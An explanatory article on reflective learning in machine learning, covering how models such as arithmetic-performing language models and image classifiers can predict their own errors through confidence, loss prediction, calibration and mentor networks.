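# Reflective learning in AI systems: models that predict where their own learning will fail

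## What it means for a system to model its own failures

Reflective learning is machine learning in which a system learns a task and also learns where it fails at it. Like an ordinary learner, the system adjusts when its mistakes are corrected, but it also builds a model of those mistakes. This model predicts which kinds of input the system will fail on, how often it will fail on them and, in the most ambitious version, which failures will remain after more training. The idea has roots in the psychology of human memory, and much of the recent work concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

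A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next piece of text, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for a probability of 10%. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already had long general training, normally on a smaller and narrower set of examples. This procedure does not require the network to represent what its errors have in common.

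### Four questions about a sum

Addition is a convenient way to show what such a representation would look like. A computer can always check the answer, and the hard part is familiar from school, where students learn to carry a 1 to the next column on the left whenever a column adds up to 10 or more. Language models have been surprisingly bad at addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

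*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes an earlier one-layer model that reached 99% accuracy but answered 901 instead of 1001 to 555 + 446. In this sum, the units column produces a carry that raises the tens column from 9 to 10, and this produces another carry that raises the hundreds column from 9 to 10. The model made the first carry but missed the second.

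A model may do most sums correctly but fail on those that require many carries. Four questions about its failures are easy to confuse.

The error signal is the loss, which measures how bad a single output was. It is only available after the model has produced the output and someone has supplied the right answer.

Before its answer to 555 + 446 is checked, a system might estimate a 70% chance that the answer is right. This estimate is its confidence. Making the estimate doesn't require an answer key, but the estimate concerns only that one sum. A system could make good estimates for individual sums without having any description of what the doubtful ones have in common.

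On which kinds of sum does the model fail? An answer to this is an error model: a learned function or description that gives the expected failure rate for a condition (a describable kind of input, such as additions with three carries) or for a sum that nobody has tried yet. Bie and colleagues supply a compact one. Many of the mistakes in their data are close-carry errors, in which the model carries a 1 out of a column that comes to exactly 9, or fails to carry out of a column that comes to exactly 10. If the model slips on each such column independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the close-carry errors largely fit this. With an illustrative *p* of 5%, a sum with one close carry comes out right 95% of the time, a sum with five 77%, and a sum with twenty 36%. (The formula covers close carries only. Most of GPT-5's mistakes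 came from misaligning the two numbers, which is a separate failure and needs a model of its own.)

Much of the difficulty lies in finding the condition that predicts failure. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, with two of them in a row, so the number of carries is a reasonable first guess. But *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that a run of consecutive carries is a poor guide to difficulty. Cascades, runs in which a column carries only because it received a carry, are a better guide. The sum 777 + 666 has three carries in a row but no cascade, because the digits in each column already add up to 13.

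*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) identifies an even narrower condition. Language models tended to get three-digit sums right when, and only when, looking one column ahead was enough to tell whether there would be a carry. 252 + 163 is easy by that rule, because the tens digits, 5 and 6, produce a carry whatever the units are. 256 + 142 is hard even though it has no carries, because the tens digits add to 9 and only the units column shows whether there will be a carry into the hundreds. An error model that counted carries would rate 256 + 142 among the sums least likely to fail.

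One failure condition can also contain another. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tested small networks trained on two-digit sums, first on the same small numbers in a three-digit layout, then on true three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and finally on sums with one. The errors that persisted late depended on the carries. A single failure rate for "three-digit sums" would have combined layout errors with arithmetic errors. An error model for one task also may not transfer to another. *Close enough?* (2026) fitted a formula for addition errors to the results of a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on two-digit multiplication. The formula fit worse than a flat line at the average error rate, even though carries did make multiplication harder.

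A learning forecast is a prediction, made before training, of which kinds of sum the model will still get wrong after training on this data. An accurate error model is not enough to make this forecast, because the result also depends on what the training data contains. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so the digits needed for a carry to pass through five particular columns in a row appear in about one random sum in 100,000. A training set of random sums therefore contains almost no long cascades, and a reasonable forecast is that the model will still fail on them.

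Whether that forecast would have been right depends on the order in which a model writes the digits of its answer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), models that wrote the answer in the usual left-to-right order did not generalise at all to carry chains longer than those in training, while models that wrote the units first generalised well. Quirke and colleagues changed the data instead. They examined the failures of early models, added many cascades to the training set, and ended with 46 models for addition, subtraction or both, of which 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million test questions. In this work, people found the pattern and chose the remedy. To make the learning forecast itself, a system would have to identify, before training began, the failures that would remain afterwards.

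### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence, error models and learning forecasts all yield probabilities, which can be good in calibration but useless in discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is the ability to rank likely failures above likely successes, regardless of the exact probabilities stated. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call this sensitivity in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*.

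Suppose a system assigns 80% confidence to each of its answers to 100 sums. It is perfectly calibrated if 80 of the answers are right, and overconfident by 25 points if only 55 are.

Suppose a system gives 60% confidence to every sum it gets right and 50% to every sum it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, because its confidence is always higher on the right answers, but its calibration is poor, because its actual accuracy is 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

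A system that answers 80 of 100 sums correctly and gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct is calibrated, but it has no discrimination because it gives its successes and failures the same number. Discrimination is enough for choosing the riskiest tenth of sums to send to a calculator, but deciding whether the remaining error rate is tolerable requires calibrated probabilities.

### Monitoring, control and who does the reflecting

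Psychologists asked people similar questions long before anyone asked language models. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into two levels. The object-level carries out a task, such as memorising vocabulary, and the meta-level holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring updates that model with information from the object-level, and control lets the meta-level start, stop or change what the object-level does. The object-level has no model of the meta-level.

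Nelson and Narens also sorted learners' judgements by when learners make them. Ease-of-learning judgements come before study and predict which items will be hard to learn. Judgements of learning come during or after study and predict performance on a later test. *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs* describes experiments in which participants rate each item from 0 (they would definitely not retrieve it) to 100 (they definitely would), and researchers compare the ratings with the test results. Feeling-of-knowing judgements concern items that the learner cannot currently recall but may still know. A judgement of learning is closely related to confidence, and an ease-of-learning judgement is the closest of the three to a learning forecast. In people, the three kinds of judgement do not correlate highly with one another, which is some reason, though only by analogy,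 not to assume that a machine skilled at one is skilled at the others.

Human monitoring can also be badly off. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49%. Learners who judge an item right after studying it may be relying on short-term memory, which is a fair guide to recall a moment later but a bad guide to recall in an exam. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, useful once checked against behaviour. It makes sense to treat a language model's self-reports the same way.

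In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) apply the two-level picture to software agents and put what they call reflective learning at its core. They start from the critic agent, a standard textbook design in which a critic scores behaviour and a learning element adjusts it. They add a layer above this that learns models of the agent and its surroundings and reasons with them. The layer can block an action, change the goals that the critic applies, or examine the learning mechanism.

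Lewis and Sarkadi leave the choice of learning algorithm open but set two conditions. The learning must be model-based, meaning that it produces a model holding some knowledge about the system and its environment. It must also be online, meaning that the system builds and updates the model step by step and can use it at any time. In the addition example, a table of failure rates by cascade length, updated after every batch of sums, would satisfy both conditions. A bare log of wrong sums would fail the first because it contains no model, and a one-off audit by engineers would fail the second. Neither condition sets a standard of accuracy, so a system could meet both with a table that is badly wrong. Lewis and Sarkadi sketch a design, so other work would have to establish how accurate such a table would be in practice.

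*Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the upper level in more detail, dividing metacognitive learning into knowledge, planning and evaluation. Knowledge covers the agent's abilities, the demands of tasks and the merits of different ways of learning, and it includes an error model. Planning decides what to learn next and how. Evaluation checks whether the plan worked and revises the next one. An addition model with all three would detect that it fails on cascades, schedule practice on them, and then test whether the practice had helped.

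Liu and van der Schaar call a learning process intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning, and extrinsic if a mechanism that humans designed in advance makes them. STaR, a method in which a language model attempts problems and then trains on its own successful reasoning, is largely extrinsic because the agent does not assess its capabilities and a fixed procedure manages the order of tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores new skills as small programs, keeps track of its own abilities and picks its next task, though its method of acquiring skills stays fixed. Liu and van der Schaar expect agents that make more of these decisions themselves to sustain their improvement better, but they acknowledge that this claim still needs systematic study.

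By this test, the cascade-rich training sets of Quirke and colleagues came from an extrinsic process. So did the error model in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned two models on multiplication, inspected their mistakes by hand, and sorted them into categories, such as a carry out of a column that comes to 9. These categories do amount to an error model, but it belonged to the researchers rather than to the language models, and synthetic errors of these kinds did not get language models to correct themselves.

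### Critique after a failure

Much work on language models uses "reflection" in a narrower sense, where the model produces an answer, receives feedback that the answer failed, writes a critique and tries again. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that "metacognition" often means only this kind of revision. Reflexion, a well-known method, uses feedback on earlier attempts to do better on a specific task, so Liu and van der Schaar classify it as task-level reflection, below reflection on learning.

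A critique can be correct without being an error model. Suppose the addition model answers 901 for 555 + 446 and, when told this is wrong, comments that the carry from the tens never reached the hundreds. The comment is correct for this sum, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any other. It also doesn't warn about 256 + 142, which is in the difficult group even though it involves no carrying.

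*AI-rithmetic* contains both a diagnosis and a prediction. To label a wrong answer as a close-carry error, Bie and colleagues line it up with the right answer, find the first wrong digit from the left, and check whether it is off by one in the direction that a neighbouring column that sums to 9 or 10 would explain. This diagnosis is possible only after the failure and requires the right answer. The prediction, (1 − *p*)^*n*, can be calculated from just the two numbers being added once somebody has estimated *p*.

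Predicting failures, unlike diagnosing them, requires knowing how often the same circumstances lead to success, which a failed episode does not show. At the 5% slip rate used earlier, a sum with four close carries comes out right 81% of the time. A critic who sees only failures will trace many of them to close carries and may wrongly predict that all such sums will fail.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, set a related requirement for monitoring in general, which counts as metacognitive only if later evaluation or control can use what it tracks. A critique that guides one retry meets this requirement, at least during that retry. Ji and colleagues use the term "adaptation" only when the consequences carry over into later behaviour, and they describe self-correction in present models as fragile and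 often dependent on prompts, verifiers or other outside support.

Some critiques apply beyond the episode that prompted them. "Carries get lost whenever a column comes to 9" is a hypothesis about when errors occur, and some agents store their critiques and search them for recurring patterns to look for hypotheses like this. The hypothesis becomes an error model once it includes a failure rate and applies to sums that weren't used to produce it. The model can then be judged by how well it predicts the errors on those sums.

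## What an error model adds to a per-example error signal

A training run already produces a loss, a gradient and output probabilities for every example. An error model is worth building only if it provides information that these do not.

The loss on an example is a single number that can be computed only once someone has supplied the right answer. If a model assigns the same probability to the correct answer on an arithmetic question and on a spelling question, the two losses are identical, so the loss does not indicate what went wrong.

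The gradient of the loss on one example has an entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. The training program uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Computing the gradient, like computing the loss, requires the right answer. The gradient is far more detailed than the loss, but its entries describe weights rather than addition problems, and no entry links the missed carry in 555 + 446 to missed carries in other problems. Training programs also usually average the gradients of many examples before changing any weights, which blurs the differences between kinds of failure.

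A model's output probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence, and computing them doesn't require the right answer. But two sums can both get a probability of 0.7 for unrelated reasons, and 0.7 may be accurate for one kind of sum and far too high for another.

A condition under which a model fails covers many examples, so finding one requires comparing error signals across examples and relating them to features of the inputs. A person can do this by sorting losses by cascade length. In loss prediction, a second learner does it instead.

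### Learning to predict the loss

In loss prediction, a second model learns by regression (fitting a function to numerical targets) to estimate the first model's loss. Its targets are the first model's losses on labelled examples, and after training it can estimate the loss on an input with no known answer. It can be a separate model or a second output head, which is a small extra network that reads the first model's internal layers. Both are error models because they give an expected loss for unseen inputs, although the conditions of failure stay implicit in their weights.

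Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, built such a head to reduce the amount of labelling needed. In active learning, a model picks the examples that people should label next, and Yoo and Kweon had it pick those with the highest predicted loss. Their head takes features from several hidden layers of an image network, compresses each set to a short vector, joins the vectors and outputs the predicted loss as one number. It trains alongside the main network.

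Yoo and Kweon first trained the head to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual loss. This failed because losses shrink as the main network improves, so the head mostly learned to follow the overall level of the loss and not the differences between images. They switched to comparing images in pairs. If image A has the higher loss, the head incurs a penalty unless its prediction for A exceeds its prediction for B by a set margin. This makes the head insensitive to the overall level, but its output is only a ranking, so the training aims at discrimination and gives up calibration.

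Given two test images, the loss-prediction head picked the one with the higher loss about 91% of the time for image classification, 70% for object detection and 75% for locating people's joints, compared with 50% for guessing. Its benefit over simpler methods depended on the task. In classification, the network reached 91.0% accuracy when the head chose the images to label, 90.6% when they were chosen by the entropy of the network's output probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), and 87.6% when they were chosen at random, so the head added little to what the probabilities already contained. For joints, where the network outputs heatmaps instead of class probabilities, predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with actual loss, compared with 0.45 for an ad hoc entropy measure computed from the heatmaps.

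A high predicted loss does not by itself mean that a label would help. The model may lack data, or the outcome may be random. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, separate the two. For any input, there is a lowest expected loss that even the best possible predictor would incur. This is irreducible noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty. Whatever the model loses beyond it is the excess risk:

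excess risk = expected loss − irreducible noise

Lahlou and colleagues use the excess risk to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of the error that more data or a better model could remove. Their method fits an error predictor to the model's losses and subtracts an estimate of the noise. They can estimate the noise by repeating a measurement on the same input and computing how much the results vary, as biologists do with replicate experiments. If repetition isn't possible, they set the noise to zero. That overstates the reducible error but has little effect on how inputs rank, as long as the noise is similar across them.

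The losses used to train the error predictor have to come from examples that the model has not trained on, since losses on training examples are misleadingly low. If the learner keeps collecting data, the recorded losses also go out of date, because a large error at some input usually shrinks once that input joins the training set. Lahlou and colleagues test the current model on each new example before training on it. They also give the error predictor information about the current training set, such as how densely it covers the area around the input, and their ablations found that giving it the input alone was not enough.

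One reason to train an error model is that a common way to estimate uncertainty, measuring disagreement within an ensemble, can miss errors. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and if they all fail in the same way, they agree on the wrong answer. Lahlou and colleagues trained networks on ten categories of photographs and then showed them pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those categories. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss was 0.43 for their error model and 0.38 for an ensemble, so the error model's ranking was somewhat better but still rough. The two tied on the coarser task of telling the house numbers from familiar images.

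### The loss a model already expects

In Yoo and Kweon's classification test, the network's own probabilities were nearly as useful as a trained head. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) explains when this should happen. In its setting, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0. The model outputs *v*, its probability that *y* is 1, and incurs a loss ℓ(*y*, *v*). The loss is assumed to be proper, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Squared loss, (*y* − *v*)², and the logarithmic loss used for language models are both proper.

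A model that outputs *v* has implicitly estimated its own loss. If the outcome really were 1 with probability *v*, the expected loss would be some number *H*(*v*). For squared loss, this is

*v*(1 − *v*)² + (1 − *v*)*v*² = *v*(1 − *v*)

Gollakota and colleagues call this estimate the self-entropy predictor and use it as the baseline that an error model has to beat. It needs no training or labels.

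Every proper loss then obeys an identity:

ℓ(*y*, *v*) = *H*(*v*) + (*y* − *v*)*H*′(*v*)

Here *H*′(*v*) is the slope of *H* at *v*. It equals ℓ(1, *v*) − ℓ(0, *v*), the difference in loss between the two outcomes, and for squared loss it is 1 − 2*v*. The identity splits an actual loss into the part that the model's output already implied, *H*(*v*), and a surprise, which is the prediction error *y* − *v* multiplied by the slope. Averaged over a condition in which the true rate is *q*, the loss is *H*(*v*) + (*q* − *v*)*H*′(*v*).

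In an invented example, a model predicts whether borrowers will repay. It gives each borrower in a self-employed group a 0.9 probability of repaying, but only 60% of them do. Its self-entropy estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its actual loss is 0.01 for each borrower who repays and 0.81 for each who doesn't, so the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

An error model fitted to these losses would learn to predict 0.33 for the group. That number is enough to recover the true rate. The surprise is 0.33 − 0.09 = 0.24 and the slope is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so *q* − *v* is 0.24 / −0.8 = −0.3, and the rate is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the model outputs 0.6 instead, its average loss falls to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The correction removes 0.09 of excess risk. The remaining 0.24 is irreducible noise, unless someone finds out more about the borrowers. (It is a coincidence of these figures that 0.09 and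 0.24 each appear twice.)

The same calculation fails at an output of 0.5. The squared loss there is 0.25 whether or not the borrower repays, so every group has an average loss of 0.25 whatever its true rate. The slope *H*′(0.5) is zero, so the surprise is also zero. In each row of the following table, the model overestimates the true rate by 0.3, and correcting the output would reduce the average loss by 0.09.

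| Model's output | True rate | Self-entropy estimate | Actual average loss | Surprise | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.33 | +0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | +0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

The mistake is equally serious in all four rows, but an error model would detect it clearly only in the row with an output of 0.9. In the bottom row, the loss is lower than the model's output implied, which also reveals a wrong probability. Gollakota and colleagues suggest avoiding the blind spot by predicting several proper losses whose blind spots lie at different outputs. Logarithmic loss would not help as the second loss, because it too is the same for either outcome at an output of 0.5. The second loss has to penalize the two kinds of mistake unequally.

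### What the error model gets to see

How much an error model can find depends on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels.

A prediction-only error model uses only the model's output. Suppose that the self-employed are a tenth of the borrowers to whom the model gives 0.9, and that the other nine tenths repay at a rate of 93.3%. If 90% of the whole group repay, the output of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, and the average loss is 0.09, which equals the self-entropy estimate. For any calibrated predictor, the average loss equals the loss that the predictions imply, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) lists as a guarantee of "no surprises". A prediction-only error model would therefore find no discrepancy between the estimated and actual average loss for these borrowers.

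An input-aware error model also receives the information the model had about each borrower, so it can learn to predict a loss of 0.33 for the self-employed and a lower loss for everyone else. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a similar case in medicine, where a predictor is calibrated over all patients but badly miscalibrated for a small group with a certain medical history.

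At the third level, a representation-aware error model also receives a processed version of the input. This version may be internal, such as the hidden-layer features that Yoo and Kweon's head and probes on a network's activations use, or external, such as features from a different network or a doctor's notes. Internal features save work, but a sufficiently powerful error model could recompute them from the input, whereas external features may contain facts that are not in the input.

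Each level has a matching standard of calibration. Multicalibration requires a predictor's probabilities to be right on average in many subgroups, not only overall. A weight function *c* assigns each case a number between −1 and 1, for instance 1 for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute average of (*y* − *v*)*c* over a chosen class of such functions, where *y* is the outcome and *v* is the predicted probability. The standard is ordinary calibration if the functions may depend only on the predictor's output, and it becomes stricter if they may also depend on the input or a representation of it.

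The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues connects this error to loss prediction. They define the advantage of an error model as the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate, as a prediction of the actual loss, minus the mean squared error of the error model. The theorem then puts the multicalibration error between two bounds:

½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

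Each weight function here is the difference between an error model's estimate and the self-entropy estimate, multiplied by the slope *H*′. The advantage on the right is the largest achieved by any error model in a slightly expanded set, which includes blends of each model with the baseline. Among the self-employed borrowers alone, the advantage is 0.24², or about 0.058. The corresponding multicalibration error is 0.24 × 0.8 × 0.3, also about 0.058, which lies between the bounds of 0.029 and 0.24.

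The proof uses the identity that the self-entropy estimate differs from the actual loss by exactly (*y* − *v*)*H*′(*v*). An error model can improve on the estimate only if its adjustments correlate with these differences. In that case, the adjustment multiplied by *H*′ is a weight function under which *y* − *v* does not average to zero, which is a multicalibration violation. Conversely, given a violation of this form, moving the self-entropy estimate a small step in the direction of the violation gives an error model with a positive advantage. Anyone who finds a violation can also use it to lower the original predictor's squared loss.

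Users may not need a separate error model for each loss they care about. Gollakota and colleagues show that, given a suitable learning algorithm, one can train a single predictor whose self-entropy estimates nearly match the best error model in a chosen class for every proper loss that varies smoothly enough. Training an error model for each of these losses would be impossible because there are infinitely many.

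### Testing the equivalence

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six types of predictor, from naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to small neural networks. For each predictor, they measured the calibration error in 13 or 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education, and took the largest of these errors as the multicalibration error. They then fitted four types of input-aware error model to the squared loss.

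The error models' advantage over self-entropy grew with the predictor's multicalibration error. With naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the error model also gained most in the subgroups with the worst calibration. This was unexpected for decision trees, which the experimental design had listed among the methods that tend to be well calibrated. With logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the error model gained almost nothing, even within subgroups. The pattern agrees with the theorem, though it comes from two tabular datasets and from subgroups that people chose in advance.

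Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ran a related test on image networks as part of a study of selective classifiers, which decline to answer when their confidence is low. They held back 20% of the training images and used them to fit a small error model to predict from the network's last hidden layer whether the network's answer would be wrong. The baseline was one minus the network's highest output probability.

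On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, the error model's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the advantage grew substantially for an ordinary network but stayed flat for an ensemble of five. On a dataset of 196 car models, it stayed flat only for the ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that on the harder tasks, an ordinary network's confidence doesn't capture all the available information about its mistakes. But their graphs show only the change in the advantage since the first pass through the data, not its size, so a flat line doesn't show that the error model had nothing to add.

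They also tried temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It improved calibration but barely changed which answers ranked as most doubtful, and the error model's advantage on CIFAR-100 still grew. An error model needs information besides the confidence to separate two inputs with similar confidence.

Gollakota and colleagues point out that when a classifier has a second head to predict its loss, either that head does not do much better than self-entropy, or it does better and the main head is making mistakes that training could correct. Ideally, training would correct those mistakes and make the second head redundant. Until then, the second head may still be useful for exposing groups of inputs on which the main head is miscalibrated. It has a clearer role in tasks where the output doesn't imply a loss. For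 example, Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, has a head that estimates how well each predicted outline overlaps the true one. The outline itself provides no self-entropy estimate for this head to duplicate.

### Are predictable errors fixable?

A general objection to error models is that if a system could predict its errors, it could have removed them, so a well-trained system has no predictable errors left. The equivalence makes this objection precise. The objection depends on four premises.

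1. The error model predicts the loss on some condition better than the system's own output does.
2. The difference between the two estimates shows in which direction the output is wrong.
3. The system has access to everything that the error model uses.
4. Moving the output in that direction lowers the loss.

For probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome, an input-aware error model with an advantage satisfies all four. In the borrower example, the error model predicts 0.33, while self-entropy gives 0.09. The slope shows that the output of 0.9 is too high, the input includes employment status, and lowering the output to 0.6 reduces the loss.

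When an error model predicts a system's errors from the same input features, it shows only that the system could have removed those errors. The naive Bayes classifiers had the same features as their error models and still made predictable errors, because their training had no step for finding them. Fitting an error model also takes labelled examples that the original system has not trained on, so part of the apparent self-knowledge comes from new data. A fair comparison would also train the original system on those examples and check whether any advantage remained.

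An error model may have information that the system lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network that screens X-rays and was trained on data from several hospitals. A hospital that uses the network also has its patients' medical histories. An error model that uses these histories could find patients for whom the network is unreliable, even if the network had made the best possible use of every X-ray. The hospital could then use the histories to correct errors that the network could not have avoided with the X-rays alone.

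A system's record of its past errors can help predict new errors that the current input alone would not reveal. *TEFL* (2026) proves that when measurements of a changing quantity are noisy, even a forecaster that knows the true process can make errors that are correlated from one step to the next. A corrector that sees the recent errors can reduce the forecaster's errors without changing the forecaster itself. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) audited a fixed forecasting model on five standard datasets and found this kind of dependence over time. Summary statistics of a single input window did not show the dependence, so a corrector would have had to track the errors as they arrived.

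**Irreducible noise.** After the correction, the borrower model outputs 0.6 and has an average loss of 0.24, which it predicts exactly but can't reduce. So a predictable loss is evidence of a fixable mistake only if the prediction is more accurate than self-entropy, which already accounts for the noise that the output implies.

Many systems output a plain number with no probabilities attached, and then nothing screens out the noise. Under squared loss, the example that Lahlou and colleagues work through gives

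expected loss = noise variance + (forecast − true mean)²

An expected loss of 4 could come from a perfect forecast of a noisy quantity, from a forecast that is 2 too high, or from one that is 2 too low. An error model that learns to predict the 4 can therefore identify where losses are large, but not whether to raise the forecast, lower it, or leave it alone. The second premise fails for this reason. Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception, because the size of the loss reveals the direction of the mistake.

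To correct a numerical forecast, an error model has to predict the signed error, meaning how far the forecast falls above or below the truth. *MORA* (2026) calculates how much a linear correction based on a per-example error signal improves on adding the best constant. It lowers the expected squared error by the square of the covariance between the signal and the signed error, divided by the variance of the signal. If the covariance is zero, the correction gains nothing, even if the signal tracks the error's size well. *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) adds that a flexible corrector can mistake noise for structure and make forecasts worse, so its method applies a correction only if held-out data support it.

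Noise and difficulty are also hard to tell apart in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on multiple-choice exam questions and measured how far its confidence fell short of ranking every right answer above every wrong one. The shortfall was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. But they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are hard but have a clear answer, and more training might help with those.

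**Open-ended tasks.** Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 fixes a model's output when that output is a probability, but on an open-ended task it corrects only the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a language model gives 0.9 confidence to its answers on cascade sums and gets 60% of them right. As with the borrowers, an error model can lower the confidence to 0.6. This reduces the squared loss on the confidence from 0.33 to 0.24, but 40% of the sums are still wrong.

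A system choosing between two possible answers can switch to the other one if it learns that its answer is probably wrong. The sum of two three-digit numbers can be any of 1,799 totals, and learning that 901 is wrong still leaves 1,798 possibilities. An essay or a computer program has no useful list of alternatives. The fourth premise fails because the error model gives no direction in which to move the output.

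An error model is more useful for correcting answers when it is more specific. Knowing that sums with cascading carries are right 60% of the time doesn't show how to correct a wrong answer. Knowing that the carry into the hundreds gets lost when the hundreds digits add up to 9 suggests a correction, such as adding 100 to 901 to get 1001. A predicted loss is a single number, so it can't specify a correction like this.

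Gollakota and colleagues extend their theory from probabilities to other outputs, provided that no fixed rule for swapping outputs would lower the system's loss. A decent image classifier satisfies this condition, because changing every "cat" to "dog" wouldn't improve it. The condition is much less helpful for free text, where the same output rarely occurs twice, so there is little data for learning a swap or ruling one out. Rabanser and Papernot leave open-ended generation to future work, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to turn the probabilities of a long text into one score for deciding whether to answer.

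In open-ended tasks, a system can have an accurate error model and still make the errors it predicts. But it can use the predictions to decide what to do with an input. For example, a system that expects to get 40% of cascade sums wrong can send them to a calculator, decline to answer them, or request more training examples of that kind.

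## Learning an error model from a record of failures

The usual way to build an error model is to run the system on many inputs, record where it succeeds and fails, and fit a predictor to the record.

1. **Run the system.** For the addition model, this could mean 10,000 sums that were not in its training data. The successes belong in the record too, because a failure rate needs both.
2. **Label the results.** A computer can check sums, but agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools) are harder to grade, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, examined 630 records of attacks on agents and found a gap of 73 to 100 percentage points between the attack success rate according to a language-model judge and the rate in real execution. An error model fitted to such labels would learn to predict the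 judge's verdicts instead of the agent's failures.
3. **Describe the inputs.** The predictor can receive the raw digits or features that somebody has computed from them, such as the number of carries. With raw digits, it has to find the relevant condition itself. With carry counts alone, it could never find out that 256 + 142 is hard.
4. **Fit a predictor or group the failures.** A predictor gives a failure probability for each input. Grouping gives a list of conditions, each with its own rate.
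5. **Test on conditions left out of the fit.** Holding back a random tenth of the sums shows only how well the error model does on more of the same. Holding back every cascade longer than three columns shows whether what it learned extends to a kind of sum it has not met.

### A network that predicts another network's mistakes

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, followed this procedure for image classifiers. They call the classifier the mentee and keep its weights fixed. A second network, the mentor, receives the same image and predicts whether the mentee will classify it correctly. The mentor doesn't need the mentee's answer, so it can predict before the mentee runs. Han and Zhang used both ResNet50 and ViT in each role. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches step by step, and ViT is a transformer, which can relate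 distant parts of an image directly.

The mentor has two outputs. One is the probability that the mentee is right, and the other is an imitation of the mentee's probabilities over all the categories. The training loss combines them:

*L* = α × (loss on right or wrong) + (1 − α) × (loss on imitation), with α = (*n*/*N*)^*q*

Here *n* is the current pass through the data, *N* is the total number of passes, and *q* sets how fast the balance changes. Training therefore begins mostly with imitation and ends with predicting mistakes. On CIFAR-10, dropping the imitation loss lowered the mentor's accuracy from 64.9% to 59.3%.

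The record of failures came from nine sources. One was the ordinary test images of each dataset, and four were copies of those images with speckle noise, blur, spatter or oversaturated colours. The other four were adversarial images, for which an attack program uses the mentee's weights to compute small pixel changes likely to cause a mistake. Mentees still got some of the altered images right, so every source supplied both successes and failures. Han and Zhang trained the mentors on 70% of the original images, along with the altered copies of those images, and tested them on the rest, so no test image was a copy of a training image.

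Both mentees were right 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, which left few mistakes for a mentor to learn from. Han and Zhang therefore filled each training batch with equal numbers of right and wrong cases. They scored a mentor by averaging its accuracy on images the mentee got right and its accuracy on images the mentee got wrong, so guessing scores 50%.

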